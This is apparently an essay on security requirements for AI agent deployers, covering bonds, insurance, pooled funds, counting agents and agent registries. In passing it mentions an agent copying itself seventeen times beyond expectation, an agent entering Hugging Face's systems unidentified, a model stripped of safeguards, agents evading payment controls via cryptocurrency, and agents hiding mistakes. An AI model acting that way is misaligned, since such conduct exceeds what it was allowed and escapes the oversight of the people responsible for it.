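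### Driverless cars and repeat prescriptions

For more than a decade, California has required manufacturers that test driverless cars on public roads to show $5 million of insurance, a surety bond for that amount or proof that they can cover the sum themselves. An ordinary driver in the state needs $30,000 of cover for injury to one person. The $5 million requirement is the same whether a manufacturer tests one car or several hundred.

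One serious accident can cost more than $5 million. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then owned mainly by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports. She didn't have to depend on the $5 million, because Cruise had a rich owner. California also suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxi business. For a company of that size, the threat of losing permission to operate was probably a stronger incentive than a fixed amount of insurance.

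Utah's AI office can relax state rules for a limited trial. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews patients' existing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers and medicines for attention deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system acts alone. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers the system.

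The pilot avoids some of the difficulties insurers have with agents. The system has one defined job, each patient already has a prescription from a doctor, and the early reviews produce data on errors before the insurer takes on the risk of unsupervised decisions. However, 250 reviews could easily miss a rare mistake. The arrangement also covers only one company, under an agreement with the state, so it doesn't require other businesses that deploy agents in Utah to buy insurance.

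## Who should post the security, and how much

If a legislature requires security for the mistakes of AI agents (a bond, insurance or cash set aside), the deployer is usually the best choice to provide it. The choice is less obvious than for a car, which has a registered owner. An agent that overpays for a concert ticket may run on one company's model, follow a second company's instructions and shop on a third company's website, all for a customer who asked for the ticket. The amount of security should probably depend on how much damage a deployer's agents could do before anyone stopped them. A flat amount is simpler, but as a share of revenue it can cost a small deployer a thousand times as much as a large one.

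### Developer, deployer, platform or user

| | Control over the risk | Ability to pay | Ease of identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Shapes the model, but rarely sees each use | Usually high | Easy, unless someone has modified a downloadable model |
| Deployer | Sets the agent's instructions, access and limits | Often low | Varies widely |
| Platform (a marketplace or payment service) | Can block agents and payments | Usually high | Easy |
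| User | Chooses the task and approves the limits | Low for most consumers | Hard for a stranger |

The main argument for requiring the deployer to post security is that it controls the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a deployer that can configure, constrain and shut down an agent probably has legal control of it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would assign responsibility to whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk. Under its proposal, the agent's provider would answer for actions outside the agent's authority and for missing logs, and a high-risk provider might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. The deployer may have no money to pay claims, but security is meant to solve that problem.

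Developers are richer than deployers, and they can fix a fault in a model once for everybody. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two ways to make them pay: product liability for defective designs, and court orders to give up profits unjustly made at others' expense. But the largest developers can already pay for most accidents, so a bond would add little. If they had to post security for every deployer, they would probably raise prices for careful and careless customers alike.

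*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a way to involve developers without asking them for a bond. The agent's insurer would pay the victim first, then recover the money from whoever was at fault, which would be the developer if the model caused the accident. Standard contracts usually limit that recovery to about a year's fees, so the law would have to override that limit.

Platforms are easy to find and can turn agents away. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a platform that lets thousands of agents interact without moderation has made a safety decision and should be held responsible for it. That seems right for harm that the platform's own rules encourage. But if a platform had to guarantee every agent for ordinary purchases, it might admit only its own agents and those of a few large companies. It would be better to make platforms check that a deployer has security than to make them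 provide it.

The argument for making the user post the security is that the user decided to let the agent act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 so that the user, as the agent's "keeper", would be strictly liable if the agent was known to be dangerous. It also notes that this is difficult to apply because an agent may never have misbehaved before. *Acting with AI* (2026) has a more moderate rule, under which users bear more of the fault if they had a real chance to review the agent's actions and knowingly switched to autonomous mode. This rule is a sensible way to divide blame after an accident, but a poor reason to make a million shoppers buy insurance when the deployer could buy one policy covering them all.

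### What to count

A charge for each agent would be harder to apply than state registration of each car, because an agent can copy itself. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and some of the agents disappear when the job ends. It is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. One existing model, Kimi K2.5, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task.

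Suppose the law required $10,000 of security per agent. If every copy counted, the household assistant would need $180,000 of security for a job lasting twenty minutes. If copies didn't count, a deployer could run its whole business as copies of one agent and post only $10,000. A deployer could also post less by merging several agents into one that did the same work with the same risk. A per-agent requirement would also discourage some precautions, because adding a second agent to check the first would double the security required.

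Counting transactions avoids this problem, but the count is a poor measure of the amount at risk, because one order for $1,000 puts as much at risk as 100 orders for $10. The value of the orders is a better measure for an agent that spends money. It doesn't work for an agent that updates other firms' records, because such an agent can cause $1,000,000 of harm without making a payment.

Companies are easier to count than agents, but an owner can split one business into many companies. *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (Street, 1958), a New York judge's ruling, describes a family that owned 300 taxis through 150 companies with two cabs each. One of the taxis hit a woman and fractured her pelvis. The company that owned it had a $5,000 bond for her injuries and two cabs worth $2,300 each. She could hope to collect at most $9,600, and the family's representatives offered her $3,500.

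Splitting taxi fleets into small companies was common. In 1937, 380 companies owned New York's 8,424 fleet taxis. By 1958, 2,120 companies owned 6,816, so the average company had shrunk from 22 cabs to three. Street accepted that lower taxes on small companies explained some of the change but thought the main motive was to avoid paying victims. The city's taxi licences were worth about $17,000 each, far more than the cabs, and victims couldn't seize the licences either.

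*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) concerned an owner with ten two-cab companies. In dissent, Judge Keating argued that the legislature had set a minimum amount of insurance to help victims of people who could afford no more, not to protect owners who split up a profitable fleet. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the majority held that a shareholder isn't personally liable merely because a company has too little capital or belongs to a fragmented group.

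Arbel and colleagues doubt that owners would create a separate company for every agent, because each one would cost money to register and capitalise. The taxi owners faced similar costs and set up separate companies anyway. A law for deployers should therefore treat companies under common control as one, both when it sets the amount of security and when victims collect. The taxi law required a bond for each cab, so splitting the fleet didn't reduce the bonds, but it did reduce the other assets victims could reach.

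The best basis for setting the amount is probably the total harm that all of a deployer's agents could do before somebody stopped them. Suppose a purchasing company's bank limits its agents' spending to a total of $10,000 a day, and the company checks the accounts once a week. A fault could cost $70,000 before anyone noticed. If the company checked daily, the figure would fall to $10,000. This measure doesn't depend on how many agents share the limit, and it gives the company a reason to keep the limit low.

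This is harder to apply to agents that don't handle money. A regulator could estimate the harm from the number of outside records an agent can change and the usual cost of repairing one. The estimates would be rough, but basing the security on them would give companies a reason to cap the number of records their agents can change. The record-updating company in the earlier example gained nothing from such a cap, but it would save money if the cap reduced the security it had to post.

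### How to set the amount

A flat sum is easy to understand and check, but it will be the wrong amount for most deployers. For example, $100,000 is far more than a restaurant-booking service needs and only a tenth of what the record-updating company could destroy. It also might not make that company careful, because a bond adds to what the owners can lose only if they guarantee it, and they needed at least $400,000 at stake for the company's check to pay for itself.

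Security set as a share of yearly orders grows with the business. Suppose deployers earn a 2% commission on orders and must post security worth 1% of their yearly orders. A deployer with $40,000 in revenue handles $2 million of orders and posts $20,000. One with $40 million in revenue handles $2 billion and posts $20 million. If a surety charged both 2% of the bond limit, each would spend 1% of its revenue on the bond. But a careful deployer posts as much as a careless one with the same orders, so the rule gives neither a reason to improve.

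Basing the amount on tested failure rates would reward deployers for using more reliable agents. Suppose the smaller deployer's agent makes 40,000 purchases a year at $50 each, and it gets three out of 1,000 test purchases completely wrong. The regulator would expect 120 bad purchases a year, costing $6,000, and could require some multiple of that as security, so halving the failure rate would halve the amount the deployer has to post.

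But three failures are too few for a good estimate. The true cost could plausibly be anywhere from $1,200 to $17,500 a year. With 30 failures in 10,000 tests, the range would narrow to between about $4,000 and $8,600. Even then, the tests would miss very rare failures, as licensing tests would, and an average is little help in estimating the losses on a day when one fault affects every customer.

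A sensible compromise is to base the security on the harm the agents could do, then reduce it for precautions that work when tested. For example, a regulator can test a $10,000 daily spending limit by trying to spend $10,001 in a day. The rule would also need a minimum and a maximum. Without a maximum, a small company with access to a hospital's records might need a bond that no surety would issue, and so be unable to deploy its agents. That may be the right result for some agents, but the legislature should decide it openly rather than leave it to a formula.

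### What a $100,000 requirement costs

At a premium of 2%, a $100,000 surety bond costs $2,000 a year. A deployer that posts cash instead pays $8,000 a year if its cost of capital is 8%. Some small deployers might have to pay a surety 12%, or $12,000 a year, a rate similar to what inexperienced mortgage brokers paid. The table shows each cost as a share of revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Bond at 2% ($2,000) | Cash at 8% ($8,000) | Bond at 12% ($12,000) |
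|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| $400,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 3% |
| $4 million | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| $40 million | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.03% |

The burden is even heavier relative to profit. If the smallest deployer keeps 10% of its revenue, it earns $4,000 a year. The cheap bond takes half of that profit, and the cash deposit takes twice that profit. The company could raise its prices by 5% to pay for the bond, but its largest competitor wouldn't need to.

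Cash would be cheaper than a 12% bond, but a business with $40,000 in revenue is unlikely to have $100,000 to spare, and the same is true of most companies that could save money by posting cash. The requirement would be a small expense for established businesses with good credit, which is a good reason to be suspicious if they are the ones asking for it.

### Relief for small deployers

The simplest relief is an exemption. It should depend on the harm a deployer's agents could do, not on revenue, because a company that earns $40,000 in commission may handle $2 million of other people's money. If the law exempted deployers whose agents could lose no more than $10,000, many shopping and booking services would qualify by setting a spending limit.

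If the exemption ended abruptly at $10,000, a deployer whose agents could lose $9,900 would post nothing, while one whose agents could lose $10,100 might need a full bond. Some deployers would stop growing at the threshold, and others would split into several companies. A better rule would require security only for potential losses above $10,000, so the second deployer would post $100, and would combine the totals of companies with the same owners. The security would not cover the first $10,000 of customers' losses, but most customers could bear their own small share, especially if their card issuer covered it.

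Small deployers could also share a fund. Suppose 100 of them each have a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. If each posts its own $100,000 in cash, it gives up $8,000 a year in returns and pays an average of $1,000 a year in claims, for a total of $9,000. If they share a $1 million fund, each puts in $10,000, gives up $800 a year in returns, and pays an average of $1,000 a year to replenish the fund, for a total of $1,800. If their failures are independent, the fund will almost never face more than the ten claims it can cover in a year.

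The fund is much less safe if its members use the same model. A fault that hit 50 of them at once would produce $5 million in claims, and victims would recover only 20% of their losses. Sharing losses also gives members less reason to take care, because a member that causes a $100,000 loss pays only $1,000 if everyone contributes equally. The fund should therefore make the responsible member repay first, as a surety would. It would also need admission rules that existing members couldn't use to keep out competitors.

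A public guarantee would help deployers that sureties refuse. Suppose the government covered 80% of the losses on $100,000 bonds for 10,000 small deployers, and 1% of them failed each year, each causing losses up to the bond's limit. Taxpayers would pay $8 million a year, before any fees or repayments. More competition might be worth that much, but the guarantee would also give sureties less reason to inspect their clients, as the Small Business Administration's guarantee of builders' bonds can. An exemption combined with a shared fund looks better, at least until there is evidence that sureties are refusing careful deployers.

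### Companies that close and reopen

A deployer facing a large claim can close and start again under another name, a long-standing problem in US trucking. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) looked for "chameleon carriers", trucking and bus companies that register again to hide their past. It counted new applicants whose details matched those of an existing company with a motive to hide, such as a record of safety violations, and found 759 in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Of these applicants, 18% had severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants.

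Matching can't prove that an applicant is a chameleon, and it misses anyone who uses a cousin's name and a new address. But the difference in crashes suggests that it finds companies worth investigating. The federal regulator now uses a similar method. In a June letter to the Senate, FMCSA (2026) reported investigating about 1,400 suspicious applications since January 2025 and refusing more than 600. It planned to increase the number of applicants it screens each year from about 94,000 to 480,000, partly by checking companies when they change their details.

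Refusing an applicant is easier than closing an operating company. GAO described a slow legal process, low maximum fines and companies with several registration numbers. The problem was still serious enough in 2026 that a House highway bill included a provision against chameleon carriers, according to Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers’ true colors* (2026).

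A regulator of deployers could match owners, addresses and bank accounts in the same way. It might also compare agents' instructions, since a reopened company would probably reuse them. Bonds would help too, because if the owners had personally guaranteed the old company's bond and never repaid the surety, other sureties would have good reason to turn them away.

### Foreign deployers and individuals

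A deployer abroad may ignore both the requirement to post security and any judgment against it. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes penalising commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is registered, so that foreign developers of advanced models would have to register in order to sell. Merchants and payment companies could check deployers' security in the same way. A bond from a domestic surety would be especially useful, because victims could collect at home instead of suing in another country.

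The rule works only to the extent that businesses enforce it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that agents shut out of ordinary payment systems could turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse such transactions unless a person has authorised them. But a deployer trying to avoid the rule could use a model without that training.

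Individuals who run downloadable models at home are in effect the deployers, with no company behind the agent and no developer able to switch it off. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of an OpenAI model from which other people have removed most of the safeguards. Requiring a bond from every hobbyist would be hard to enforce and mostly pointless, since most of their agents will never handle anyone else's money. It makes more sense to require one when an agent requests something valuable, such as a payment account or permission to change a company's records.

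None of this applies to an individual whose agent breaks into other people's systems without asking. A victims' fund, like the one the European Parliament suggested for robots in 2017, could pay some of those claims. But registered deployers would probably have to finance it, so careful deployers would pay for harm caused by people who had avoided registering.

### Claims that arrive after the cover ends

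A business may discover corrupted records long after the agent that damaged them has gone. If the deployer's insurance covers only claims made while the policy is in force, and the deployer stops paying premiums in March, the insurer will pay nothing to a victim who finds the damage in June. A policy that covers accidents during its term would still pay, but insurers charge for the uncertainty about later claims, and they have little history with agents on which to base the price.

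The law could require any bond or policy to cover what the agent did during the term of that bond or policy, for claims made up to three years later. A deployer that had posted $100,000 in cash would then have to leave it locked up for three years after closing down, at a cost of $24,000. A surety could instead charge for the later claims through its premium while the deployer was still earning. The deployer would also have to keep its agents' records for the same three years.

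### What agent identifiers would solve

Many of these rules depend on knowing whose agent is at work. Hadfield and colleagues propose that the registered identity described earlier should work like a number plate. An agent would register with a third party. The other side of a deal would see only a code, but could ask the registry to trace it if something went wrong. For a risky transaction, the other side could also ask what the agent was authorised to do. The system would have to record how agents were copied and merged, and work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

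With such a system, the number of agents a deployer ran would matter much less. Eighteen copies of an agent could carry codes that led to the same company and the same bond. The registry could also show whether the bond was still in force and how much of it was left after earlier claims, so a supplier could check before shipping $30,000 of goods on credit. As Hadfield points out, revoking the registration would work as an off-switch if businesses had to refuse unregistered agents.

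The proposals differ on whether to make this compulsory. Hadfield and colleagues would let industry begin without new legislation and let each business decide how much to check. Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to require both registration and checking, because strangers hurt in an accident cannot check anything beforehand, dishonest agents can show false credentials, and some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with. Their argument is stronger when the victims are strangers than it is for purchases, where merchants that want to get paid may adopt identifiers without a law.

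An identifier leads the victim to somebody, but that person may have no assets, live abroad or have lent their name for a fee. It also doesn't help when an agent enters a system without showing one, as happened at Hugging Face. And it may not settle who was at fault. *Operational Agency* gives the example of an agent that picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a shared platform. Even if every agent had a valid identifier, the harm might not trace back to any one person's choices.

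Arbel and colleagues think identifying owners isn't enough, because owners can't supervise everything their agents do. They propose that AI agents run companies that belong to people but hold their own money. An agent that caused harm would lose resources it needed for its goals, so it would have a reason to take care. This contradicts Desai and Riedl, who think software doesn't respond to penalties as people do. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models adjust to changing legal penalties, but that is weak evidence of how agents would behave with real money and a chance to hide their mistakes. Even if Arbel and colleagues are right, agents with legal personality would need assets or insurance to pay claims, as Hadfield accepts, so a legislature would still have to decide how much to require.
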